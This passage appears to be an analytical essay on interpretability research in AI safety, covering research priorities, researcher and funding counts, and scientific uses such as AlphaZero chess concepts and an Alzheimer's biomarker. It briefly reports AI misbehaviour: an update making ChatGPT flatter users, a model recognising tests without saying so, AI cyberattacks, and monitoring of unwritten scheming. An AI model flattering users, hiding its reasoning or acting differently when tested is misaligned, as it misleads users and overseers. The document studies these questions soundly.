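Anthropic changed its plans for much the same reason. A day after AISI's report, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's interpretability team had aimed to understand neural networks completely by breaking them into parts. It now gives more weight to work that could help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, chiefly detecting misaligned thinking that a model does not write down and tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour. Lindsey reported that Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems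 without written reasoning, and that Anthropic increasingly needed to investigate real incidents, including cyberattacks by AI systems. The team still does some basic research on how models think and generalise.

The field's two best-known company teams have both moved away from complete reverse-engineering. DeepMind's team did so because progress was slow, and Anthropic's largely because the need had become urgent. Neither yet has a tool that could do the job of a chain-of-thought monitor. Probes use little enough compute to run on every token, but there are few real examples of scheming to train them on. An NLA doesn't need such examples, but it writes hundreds of tokens to explain a single activation, and Anthropic considers it impractical for reading whole transcripts or monitoring a training run.

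## How much talent and money interpretability attracts

Even if interpretability has produced a few successful audits, as well as probes that detect misuse with little compute, too many people may be working on it. Segerie made this complaint in 2023, mostly using figures about newcomers. At ARENA, an intensive course in technical AI safety, 14 of the 16 research projects in June 2023 were on interpretability. Apart Research's interpretability hackathons drew 3.12 times as many participants as its hackathons on other safety topics. Segerie was less sure that this imbalance existed among experienced researchers.

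### Why newcomers choose it

Interpretability research is easy to start. GPT-2 is free and runs on one ordinary graphics card, so a student who can program may find something interesting in it within weeks. Segerie recalled that he asked himself, "I have a math/ML background, how can I recycle that?" and went into interpretability without asking many more questions.

The results are also easier to publish than most safety results. Hobbhahn and Chan thought mechanistic interpretability was especially well suited to academic venues, because it is less speculative than other safety research and overlaps with established fields. A doctoral student who needs papers to get a job can work on safety this way without much career risk.

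Prestige probably adds to the attraction. Segerie observed that interpretability mentors were among the hardest to get a place with, and that people worked hard, got rejected and lost motivation.

Interpretability results are easy for funders to understand. In 2024 Anthropic strengthened a single feature in one of its models, which made the model bring up the Golden Gate Bridge whatever anyone asked. It seemed to Neel Nanda that this demonstration impressed a lot of venture capitalists. A better procedure for testing models may do more for safety, but nobody can demonstrate it in one minute.

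The safety label gives all these people another reason to work on interpretability, since they can do work they already find interesting while believing that it reduces a serious danger. Segerie called interpretability a honeypot for junior researchers and thought most of them should then move on to something else.

### What recent counts show

Nobody has published a reliable count of safety researchers by subfield for 2026. The most detailed headcount, from September 2025, lists about 620 full-time staff at active organisations doing technical safety research. Of these, 122 (about a fifth) work at organisations classed under interpretability and 100 at organisations classed under evaluations.

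These numbers are rough. The headcount assigns each organisation to a single research area, so all 40 people it credits to Anthropic count towards interpretability, while Google DeepMind's interpretability team falls under miscellaneous research. The compiler guessed staff numbers from websites and published work, entered Apart Research twice, and left out many academics who do safety research outside any safety organisation. Who counts as an interpretability researcher is also unclear. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) includes Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the philosopher David Chalmers in its entry for pragmatic interpretability, the approach that Nanda's team adopted, though neither is a full-time interpretability researcher.

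In 2026 a small team had a language model read the title and abstract of all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the main machine learning conferences. The model classed 2,328 of them as AI safety. Interpretability, which overtook adversarial robustness in 2023, was the largest subject, with 657 papers (28%). Alignment training had 457 and tests for dangerous capabilities had 55. Control, which studies how to use a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm, had only 9. These counts exaggerate the difference in effort between interpretability and control, because a lot of safety research appears only in reports and blog posts.

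Interpretability seems less dominant among trainees than it was. MATS is a fellowship that now places about 120 people per round with about 100 mentors in AI safety. MATS reported that 52% of fellows' presentations in winter 2023–24 featured interpretability. About 2,200 people applied for summer 2026, and they were spread more evenly across research areas (MATS, 2026). The table uses figures from MATS's *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* (2026). A stream is a mentor or group of mentors that selects its own fellows. One person could apply in several areas.

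| Research area | Streams | Applicants | Applicants per stream | Share ranked by at least one stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 8 | 604 | 76 | 6.8% |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 11 | 699 | 64 | 8.6% |
| Control and oversight | 13 | 627 | 48 | 9.4% |

More people applied to work on evaluations than on interpretability, which is surprising given Segerie's description of 2023. But interpretability had the most applicants per stream, and the figures exclude Nanda's stream, which has a separate selection process and could raise the interpretability total considerably.

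ARENA has broadened as well. In May and June 2026 its course gave a week each to interpretability, reinforcement learning and evaluations before a final week of projects, and ARENA had added material on control and alignment science. The timetable does not list the subjects participants chose for their projects, so it cannot be compared with Segerie's figure of 14 out of 16. The groups are also small enough that a popular teacher could easily change what half the participants worked on. The course that began in January had 29 in-person participants, according to ARENA.

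Grants are harder to count because most cover several subjects. In early 2025 the charitable funder Open Philanthropy offered about $40 million for technical safety research in 21 areas, only some of which were interpretability. That July the US government's AI Action Plan proposed a programme on interpretability, control and robustness, led by the defence research agency DARPA. Neither announcement set aside a sum for interpretability, and AI companies don't publish what their own teams cost, so there is no reliable total for 2025 or 2026.

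Charitable funding does look concentrated. The safety papers in the conference count credit Open Philanthropy 120 times, and the next most frequent charitable funder 10 times. If Open Philanthropy's staff misjudge the value of interpretability, other charities are probably too small to correct the mistake.

### What Goodfire's investors are buying

In February 2026 Goodfire raised $150 million from investors who valued it at $1.25 billion. By November, The Information had reported that OpenAI had explored buying the company for more than $5 billion. Safety researchers are used to much smaller sums. The $150 million would pay 100 researchers $300,000 a year for five years, with nothing left for computing. The $5 billion is less relevant to research budgets, because it would go to Goodfire's shareholders.

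People in AI safety have disagreed about what the investors expect in return. In the comments on *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, a critic could not see where more than $1.2 billion in future profits would come from unless Goodfire helped the leading companies train their models. Nanda thought this would be a bad business plan because there are only about five such customers and an outsider cannot do the hard parts, which are getting a method to work on a company's own software and finding the right settings for its model. A company could also rediscover the ideas itself, so Nanda did not expect it to pay much more than rediscovery would cost, and put the limit at about $25 million.

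Nanda would have preferred to sell to businesses that adapt open models, because there are many more of them and they have less expertise. He also thought a company that could reliably extract new scientific findings from models might earn a lot, and Goodfire had already announced clients for scientific work. Alternatively, the investors might just be making a speculative bet on something glamorous, although he would have guessed that Goodfire was too established by its February round for that.

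The talks with OpenAI suggest that Nanda underestimated what a leading AI company might pay. But his $25 million estimate was for ideas alone, and a buyer would also have acquired Goodfire's staff and software. He had mentioned that Goodfire might be hoping for such a purchase.

OpenAI's interest was partly about safety, since the talks began with its security breaches, but breaches are also very bad for business. The other investors most likely want better products and a chance at scientific discoveries, and care about safety to the extent that customers will pay for models that behave well. The published figures don't separate these motives.

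### Too large a share, or too little from one more person

Critics often object to the share of safety researchers who work on interpretability, but the share alone doesn't show whether the field has too many people or too few. A field with 5% of the researchers has too many if it has good problems and mentors for only 3%, and a field with half of them may still need more. Someone choosing a job needs to know instead how much one more person would add to the field.

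A simple model connects the two. Suppose every doubling of the people in a subject adds the same amount of value. Then n people produce a value of

V(n) = a ln n

where a measures how important the subject is, and one more person adds about a/n. Take the headcount's 120 people in interpretability and 500 in the rest of technical safety. Moving one of them out of interpretability helps if

a_other / 500 > a_int / 120, or a_int < 0.24 a_other

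A critic who wants the field to shrink must therefore believe that doubling interpretability would add less than about a quarter as much as doubling everything else. Segerie clearly believed this, since he thought two YouTube channels about AI had plausibly reduced risk more than all interpretability research combined. Someone who expects interpretability to detect misaligned thinking that models don't write down could reasonably put the figure above a quarter, and would then want the field to grow.

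Even if an extra person adds less in interpretability, persuading people to leave can still do harm, because some of them will leave AI safety altogether. Suppose 40 people quit interpretability. Of these, 25 move to other safety work and 15 take jobs in finance or ordinary software. Let v be the average value to safety of each person's work in interpretability, and w the value of what each of the 25 does afterwards. Safety gains only if

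25w > 40v, or w/v > 1.6

The new work has to be worth more than 1.6 times as much per person as interpretability. The critics may well be right that it is, but they would have to show more than a slight advantage. If the 25 spend one year in five learning their new subject, they do the work of 20 people, and the ratio has to exceed 2. It has to be higher still if some of the other 15 go to work on making models more capable. But a critic who thinks interpretability speeds up capabilities or misleads auditors can subtract that harm from v. If v falls below zero, people leaving interpretability improves safety even if none of them move to other safety work.

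How well people would do after moving is also uncertain, because mentors in different areas look for different skills. In MATS's statistical model of its summer 2026 applicants, a mathematics score one standard deviation higher roughly tripled the odds that an interpretability stream would rank someone, but made almost no difference for evaluations streams. Control and oversight streams gave more weight to software engineering and soft skills. The model rests on a few dozen successful applicants, so its exact effect sizes are unreliable, but a mathematician who is excellent at finding circuits may be only average at building evaluations.

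The complaint is much stronger for people who have not yet started. Of the 604 people who applied to interpretability streams, 563 were not ranked by any of them. If 40 of those people had prepared for something else, interpretability would have lost very little, so v would be close to zero and almost any other safety work would be an improvement. But control and oversight streams also passed over more than 90% of their applicants, so advising newcomers to change subject won't help much unless the other subjects find more mentors.

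### Whether interpretability recruits from capability research

The case of the 40 assumes that people in interpretability would otherwise do safety work. Defenders reply that many of them would otherwise be making models more capable. Nanda had hoped to attract such people to the field.

In a comment on Hobbhahn and Chan's post, Daniel Murfet, a mathematician then at the University of Melbourne, described how this might happen. His colleagues published many papers that forum readers might call capability work. If he persuaded some of them to try interpretability, they would do it because it was interesting or brought status, and they would drift towards results useful for both safety and capabilities. He still counted that as progress, since they were going to publish something either way.

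The conference count offers some support. In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers had a link to a known safety organisation or funder. In 2026, only 150 of the 954 that the team could check had one. The check misses some links, and it covers all safety papers, not just those on interpretability. But most of the field's recent growth has evidently come from researchers outside the safety organisations, and probably few of them were choosing between interpretability and a job in another safety area such as AI control. Because so many papers come from outside these organisations, interpretability's 28% share of papers can't be taken as its share of the safety community's effort.

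One critic, replying to Nanda under the same post, argued that papers exciting enough to attract academics to interpretability also attract engineers who want better architectures, and gave Hyena as an example. This critic preferred workshops where the organisers choose whom to invite. Another warned that if the field's prestige comes from people who work on capabilities, those people will give the most prestige to whatever work helps them most.

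Murfet's argument is strongest for researchers who would otherwise have made a real contribution to capabilities, and weak for those who would have published a forgettable vision paper, because AI progress loses nothing when they move to interpretability. Nobody has counted either group. But given how few capability gains anyone can trace to interpretability so far, moving a productive capabilities researcher into it probably slows AI progress a little, even if some of their new results are dual-use.

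### People who train in interpretability and then leave

Defenders also point out that people don't always stay in the subject they start in. MATS lists Marius Hobbhahn among the notable alumni of its winter 2022–23 round for publishing on mechanistic interpretability and founding Apollo Research. Segerie named Apollo in 2023 as having a new interpretability team, but the 2025 headcount lists it under evaluations, with 19 staff, and it is now one of the groups assessing OpenAI's models from inside. It would therefore be a mistake to count Hobbhahn's early interpretability work as talent lost to other safety work.

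One career does not show how common this is. MATS (2026) surveyed its alumni in 2025 and received 123 replies. The benefits they named most often were research and technical skill (32 mentions) and a stronger CV (30), both of which are useful in any branch of AI safety. But the survey recorded the type of employer rather than the research subject, so it cannot show how many people left interpretability or arrived from elsewhere. Alumni who were doing well were also more likely to answer.

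Segerie would reply that people who are going to end up in evaluations could start there. That was harder in 2023, when there was less teaching material on other subjects. Courses like ARENA now teach evaluations and control as well, so interpretability is less necessary as a way into AI safety, and the training defence is weaker. It still applies to people who would not have joined the field for anything else. A mathematician who would never have signed up for a course on testing models may join to study the geometry of a network's activations and become interested in testing later.

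### Whether private money displaces other safety work

The argument about money differs from the argument about people, because most of the investors who put $150 million into Goodfire would probably otherwise have bought shares in another technology company rather than given the money to charity. If so, their investment didn't directly take funding from other safety work, and some of it may pay for research that safety groups can use.

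Critics can answer that a well-funded company still competes for researchers. Goodfire had about 29 staff in 2025, according to the headcount, and could afford many more after the February round. If it hires ten researchers from universities and nonprofits, those institutions lose the people even though they lose no funding, and the calculation about the 40 applies to those ten. A company that answers to investors will also steer its staff towards work that sells. At Goodfire that includes using interpretability in training, which some safety researchers think could make the tools useless for auditing.

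If investors are willing to pay for interpretability, a charity's next million dollars will probably do more good in work that no investor will fund, such as technical advice for regulators. Charities still have reason to fund some interpretability research, because an auditor that refuses payment from the company it inspects, as Transluce does with OpenAI, needs someone else to pay its researchers.

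## The case for interpretability as basic science

Some defenders think interpretability would deserve support even if it produced no new safety tool for years. Neural networks do things that nobody can explain, and working out how they do them is a scientific problem in its own right. This argument doesn't depend on sparse autoencoders outperforming other methods, so it isn't weakened if a probe beats one at detecting jailbreaks. It is less clear how much money the argument justifies, or who should provide it.

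### Potts's replies to six sceptical views

In August 2025, Potts wrote a discussion document for an upcoming meeting held by Goodfire and Anthropic on the next five years of interpretability. In it, he answers six views he often hears from sceptics.

Some sceptics think that nobody can meaningfully interpret a good neural network, because faithful explanations of complex systems become too complex to use. Potts replies that networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists have not given up on understanding. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* adds that researchers can record everything inside a network and repeat any experiment. These are good points about access, but a system that researchers can observe completely may still have no explanation simple enough to use.

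Other sceptics think analysis is overrated because AI is a branch of engineering, and engineers make progress by trying things. Potts calls this a "wait and see" position, and thinks anyone who holds it should hope that somebody else is working on theory. He compares it to epidemiologists saying that they don't need genetics. He also rejects the claim that interpretability is only analysis and can never change a model. He says this defines the field too narrowly, because researchers can use its best techniques to improve models directly.

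A more careful sceptic grants that interpretability could improve models but says it hasn't. Potts disputes this, citing examples that include H3, the engineers' studies of attention, and a 2013 case in which Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus used a new way of examining an image classifier to find a better classifier.

Sceptics who appeal to the bitter lesson expect more computation to make any such improvement obsolete. Potts denies that interpretability has to lead to elaborate, hand-tailored designs. Early transformers gave each position in a text its own code. Researchers studied how this limited the models and found ways to encode position that helped make very long inputs possible. More computation alone would not have achieved this.

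Much of this defence is the claim that interpretability makes models better. That is a good answer to an engineer who thinks the field is useless, but it supports critics who think the field speeds up capabilities. Potts even advises the field to "book some more concrete wins when it comes to improving models".

Potts mostly accepts the remaining view, that interpretability is not helping with AI safety. In April 2025, an update to ChatGPT made it flatter users to an extreme degree. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives. As far as the public knows, nobody found a circuit or used mechanistic analysis. Potts wrote that he still could not point to a safety success for interpretability. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risk, he would rely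 on large teams trying to make it misbehave, and invest in interpretability for when such tests stop working.

Misuse probes and the experiments on test awareness have since given the field some successes to cite. But the lack of successes was only part of Potts's reason for advising researchers to "diversify away from AI safety". He also values what interpretability could offer linguistics and cognitive science, and he reminds discouraged researchers that people considered number theory irrelevant until modern encryption. That example shows that sceptics can be badly wrong about an obscure field, but not how often they are wrong, because nobody lists the fields that stayed obscure.

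### Ngo and Segerie on unforeseen uses

In the comments on Segerie's 2023 essay, Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, objected that going through a list of proposed uses was the wrong way to judge new science, because breakthroughs make things possible that are very hard to imagine beforehand. Nobody could have described the applications of electricity before knowing what it was, he argued, and Galileo would have struggled to justify astronomy by its practical uses.

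Ngo thought that people in AI safety spend too much time reasoning backwards from the outcome they want and too little pursuing whatever gives them useful feedback about the world. He thought interpretability was clearly the most promising way to reach a principled understanding of deep learning, and he considered that reason enough to recommend it.

Segerie answered, "This proves too much." One could say the same about any research programme, he argued, so choosing among them requires examining what each proposes and what obstacles it faces. He also wanted an argument that the harm would not outweigh the good.

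Another commenter on the essay asked why people who want to understand deep learning don't study its theory directly. The commenter's example was the neural tangent kernel, a theory that describes very wide networks in a simplified form that mathematicians can analyse. If it explained 80% of a model's behaviour, researchers could use interpretability to investigate the other 20%, and would know which observations were surprising. Ngo doubted that studying theory was more direct, because a network's abilities depend on the world that its data describe, and the theory leaves that out. He also thought earlier statistical theory had been worse than useless for predicting that deep networks would succeed.

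Researchers trained a network only on lists of moves from the board game Othello and found that it kept track of the state of the board internally. Most theories of deep learning would not have predicted this. Interpretability can therefore give theorists facts to explain, which contributes to science whether or not it makes anything safer.

Segerie is right that unforeseeable benefits cannot help anyone choose between two research programmes, since both may have them, but Ngo is also right that a field can be valuable before anyone can name its uses. Their views were closer than the exchange suggests. Ngo agreed that junior researchers were probably giving interpretability too much weight, and Segerie later wrote, in a review of his own essay, that scientific understanding had "genuine value that I was dismissing".

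### Gao's case for full understanding

In December 2025, Nanda's team explained why it had stopped pursuing near-complete reverse-engineering. The same month, Leo Gao (2025) argued in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* for continuing that work. Gao works at OpenAI but was giving a personal opinion.

Gao compares two ways of finding a bug in a program. A programmer can print a few values on each run, which gives a little information at a time and may mislead. Or the programmer can use a debugger, which shows what the program is doing and often reveals several wrong assumptions at once. Someone who studies only a model's behaviour is like the programmer printing values, and may be unable to tell whether the model is scheming.

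He also argues that advanced AI will probably look very different from current models, so knowledge that applies only to current models will go out of date. If developers know only that a safety method seems to work, it could fail at any time. Knowing why it works gives them a better idea of which changes might break it.

Gao also thinks progress is measurable even though nobody can define full understanding precisely. Researchers can write down when they think a feature activates, predict its activations from that description, and put the predictions into the model in place of the real values. If the description is right, the model should perform as well as before. Every existing technique scores zero on the field's strictest tests, so researchers use weaker ones for now.

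Gao's example of progress starts from the 2022 circuit that makes GPT-2 predict "Mary", which has more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels. His team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. To test such a circuit, they replace everything outside it with its average value over the training text and check that the model still shows the behaviour. The comparison with GPT-2 is not quite fair, as Gao acknowledges, because his team trains special models from scratch with far fewer connections than usual. He also acknowledges that neurons picked at random from these models are much harder to interpret than the ones in the chosen circuits. He hopes for a fully interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 model, from which researchers could learn how to build an interpretable GPT-2.

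One commenter called the goal unattainable. A model absorbs a great deal of the world's detail, and no person can hold all of it in mind. Even to answer one question with certainty, a researcher would have to show that nothing hidden elsewhere in the model changes the answer. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had estimated the size of the task in a comment on Segerie's essay. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, each carrying about one bit of useful information, and that human concepts make the explanation 1,000 times shorter. At 10 bits per word, that leaves

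10¹² / (1,000 × 10) = 100 million words

or about 200,000 pages.

A possible way around this comes from physics. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability*, a reply to Segerie by the researcher Dmitry, points out that an engineer can work out whether a bridge will stand without tracking every crystal in the steel, because small-scale events affect the bridge only through a few large-scale quantities such as heat and strain. If networks are similar, deception might be a large-scale behaviour that auditors can check without reading the 200,000 pages. Dmitry considers this plausible but gives it less than a 50% chance. If he is right, safety may need much less than the full understanding that Gao wants, but otherwise Gao's goal may be both necessary and out of reach.

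### What AlphaZero taught grandmasters

Segerie also claimed in his essay that interpretability had been "mostly useless for discovering facts about the world". His evidence was a study of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess only by playing against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reported that AlphaZero's network represents many human chess concepts. That finding is interesting as a fact about networks, but it taught nobody anything new about chess. Segerie wrote that people learn from programs like AlphaZero by studying their moves and don't need to examine their internals.

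Two months later, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) provided a counterexample, describing a way to extract unfamiliar concepts from AlphaZero and teach them to experts. The version published in 2025 gives the results in detail.

AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations, with a network that rates the positions. For each starting position, the team took the continuation AlphaZero preferred and several that it rejected. They then looked for a direction v in the network's activations that was stronger along the preferred line at every step:

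minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · z_t⁺ ≥ v · z_t⁻ for every step t

Here z_t⁺ and z_t⁻ are the activations at step t of the preferred and rejected lines. The norm ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of v, and keeping it small leaves most of the entries at zero.

Many of these directions represented ideas that players already knew, or worked in only one position. The team therefore trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that matched a direction, and tested whether it got better at unseen positions of the same kind. This test eliminated 97.6% of the directions. The team then tried to reconstruct each remaining direction from patterns in AlphaZero's games and in grandmasters' games. They dropped 27.1% of these because AlphaZero's games did not consistently give the better reconstruction, which left fewer than 2% of the original directions.

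Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then each tried puzzles based on three or four of the remaining concepts. They studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
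| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first moves it two squares further, which tempts Black to chase it away with a pawn, and then moves it back to the square the grandmaster chose. This seemingly pointless detour helps White because the pawn's advance weakens Black's king. White can later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still be better, whereas the same sacrifice would lose without the pawn move.

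Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. It had only four players, and the later puzzles may have been easier. The players may also have simply learned to look for strange moves. A second set of puzzles, taken at random from AlphaZero's games, would have helped test this. The team made that comparison with the weaker version of AlphaZero but not with the grandmasters. The weaker version learned much more from positions chosen for a concept than from random ones.

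How much credit interpretability deserves is also debatable. The players saw only moves, while the team used the network's internals to decide which positions belonged together and still finds the concepts hard to put into words. Segerie later called the paper "very cool" and amended his claim, but considered the work closer to a detailed study of behaviour guided by some analysis of the internals. He expects future general-purpose AI to teach people such ideas directly. That may happen, but his original claim was about the past, and this study is a fairly good exception to it.

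### A possible sign of Alzheimer's disease

Medicine would be a more important example than chess. In January 2026, Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* described work with the company Prima Mente on Pleiades, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on human DNA data. Prima Mente uses it to detect Alzheimer's disease from loose DNA fragments in blood.

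The researchers expected the model to rely on methylation, a chemical marking of DNA that earlier studies had linked to Alzheimer's. Using a sparse autoencoder, they found that nine features accounted for most of the model's performance. All nine were strongly correlated with DNA fragment length, which nobody had systematically studied in the disease.

They then built a much simpler classifier that used only fragment lengths. They trained it on data from 81 people in Oxford, about half of whom had Alzheimer's, and tested it on 25 people from a separate group. Its AUROC was 0.78. AUROC is the chance that a classifier scores a random patient higher than a random healthy person, so guessing would give 0.5. A classifier that used methylation scored 0.55, one that used cell types scored 0.54, and one that combined all three kinds of information scored 0.84. The combined classifier scored 0.51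 on Parkinson's disease, so it was probably not detecting brain disease in general.

The test on 25 new people is the only outside validation so far. With so few people, the 95% confidence interval for the fragment-length classifier runs from 0.56 to 0.95, so it could be anywhere from almost useless to excellent. Goodfire also warns that fragment length might reflect how clinics collected the data rather than the disease, and says that tests on larger groups are under way. The biotechnology publication GEN was less careful, writing that Pleiades had "demonstrated" that these patterns can act as a new class of biomarkers.

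Even if the signal is real, researchers might have found it without examining the model, because cancer researchers already use fragment patterns. Goodfire claims, more modestly, that interpretability helps people decide which hypotheses to test first. The project supports that claim, because the team had expected methylation to matter most and would have tested it first.

### Evidence about planning and deception

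Interpretability can also produce knowledge about AI models themselves, which may matter more for policy. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei starts from the view that people can't stop progress in AI but can steer it. Steering is difficult when experts disagree about basic facts. A legislator who believes that language models pick one word at a time without planning ahead will see little reason for rules about models that scheme.

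In March 2025, Anthropic's researchers reported an experiment in which they gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and had it write a second line that rhymed. It wrote one about a hunger like that of a starving rabbit. The finished line would look the same whether the model chose the rhyme first or improvised until the last word and then found one.

The model's features for "rabbit" were already active at the line break, before it began the second line. When the researchers suppressed those features, it wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they added a feature for "green" as well, it wrote a line that ended in "green". So the model had chosen the last word in advance and was writing towards it. This refutes the claim that language models never plan, but it doesn't show whether a model could pursue a hidden goal for weeks.

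A similar dispute concerns deception. One commenter on Segerie's essay observed in 2023 that models of the time were probably not hiding goals, but that people disagreed about why, and that their explanations implied very different safety plans. If models are honest only because they have no long-term goals, training them on month-long projects could lead them to deceive, whereas it might not if their honesty comes from the text they learn from. Evidence about models' internals could help decide between these explanations. The signs that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised tests without saying so are a start, although a model can recognise a test without deceiving anyone.

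Such evidence may have little effect on policy. In his review, Segerie doubted that a few examples of deception would be clear enough for policymakers to act on. He also thought demonstrations of dangerous behaviour, most of which need no interpretability, had been extremely valuable. A lawmaker can understand a transcript of a model lying more easily than a chart of the model's features. Interpretability is most useful when two explanations predict the same transcript, as they did in the rabbit example.

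### Science budgets and safety budgets

Critics can accept nearly all of this and still object that if interpretability is valuable as science, science funders should pay for it and compare it with other sciences. A charity that wants to reduce the danger from AI has to compare interpretability with work such as AI control, and new chess concepts are irrelevant to that comparison. A developer's contribution to genomics also gives no one a reason to believe that its chatbot is safe.

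One commenter on Segerie's essay suspected defenders of interpretability of a "motte and bailey", which means retreating to an easy claim when someone attacks a harder one. The easy claim, which everybody accepts, is that it would be good to understand neural networks. The harder claim is that current research is providing that understanding in a form that will help safety soon. Another commenter noted that some of what happens inside a network is crucial to its safety, but much more of it is irrelevant.

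Critics can add that capability researchers also use basic knowledge, and that calling interpretability research science does not reduce the risk that it speeds up capabilities. Segerie once gave this risk as a reason against publishing. He now thinks he was probably wrong, but he would not be very surprised if interpretability led to a kind of AI that learns from much less data.

Given this reply, scientific curiosity is a reason only for science funders and investors to pay for interpretability research. Potts's advice to diversify supports the same conclusion. If more of the field followed it, researchers would also have less reason to exaggerate how much their results matter for safety. Ngo's argument justifies some safety funding but doesn't establish how much. Dmitry acknowledges this limit in *Against blanket arguments against interpretability*, writing that his plausible stories show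 the need for some fundamental research, but not that it matters more than coordination, politics or ordinary testing.

Gao's argument about unfamiliar future models holds up better because it concerns whether safety methods will keep working. A commenter on his post strengthened it by pointing out that developers who understand the cause of a warning sign might be able to remove that cause, instead of training against the sign and making it unreliable. But the argument justifies spending safety money on interpretability only if researchers can understand enough of a model before dangerous models arrive, and Gao says that full understanding might not be possible.

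The case for studying planning and deception is strongest, because the results bear directly on how dangerous models are. A safety charity could reasonably fund experiments like the one with the rabbit when no cheaper behavioural test would answer the question, and leave the Alzheimer's research to medical funders.
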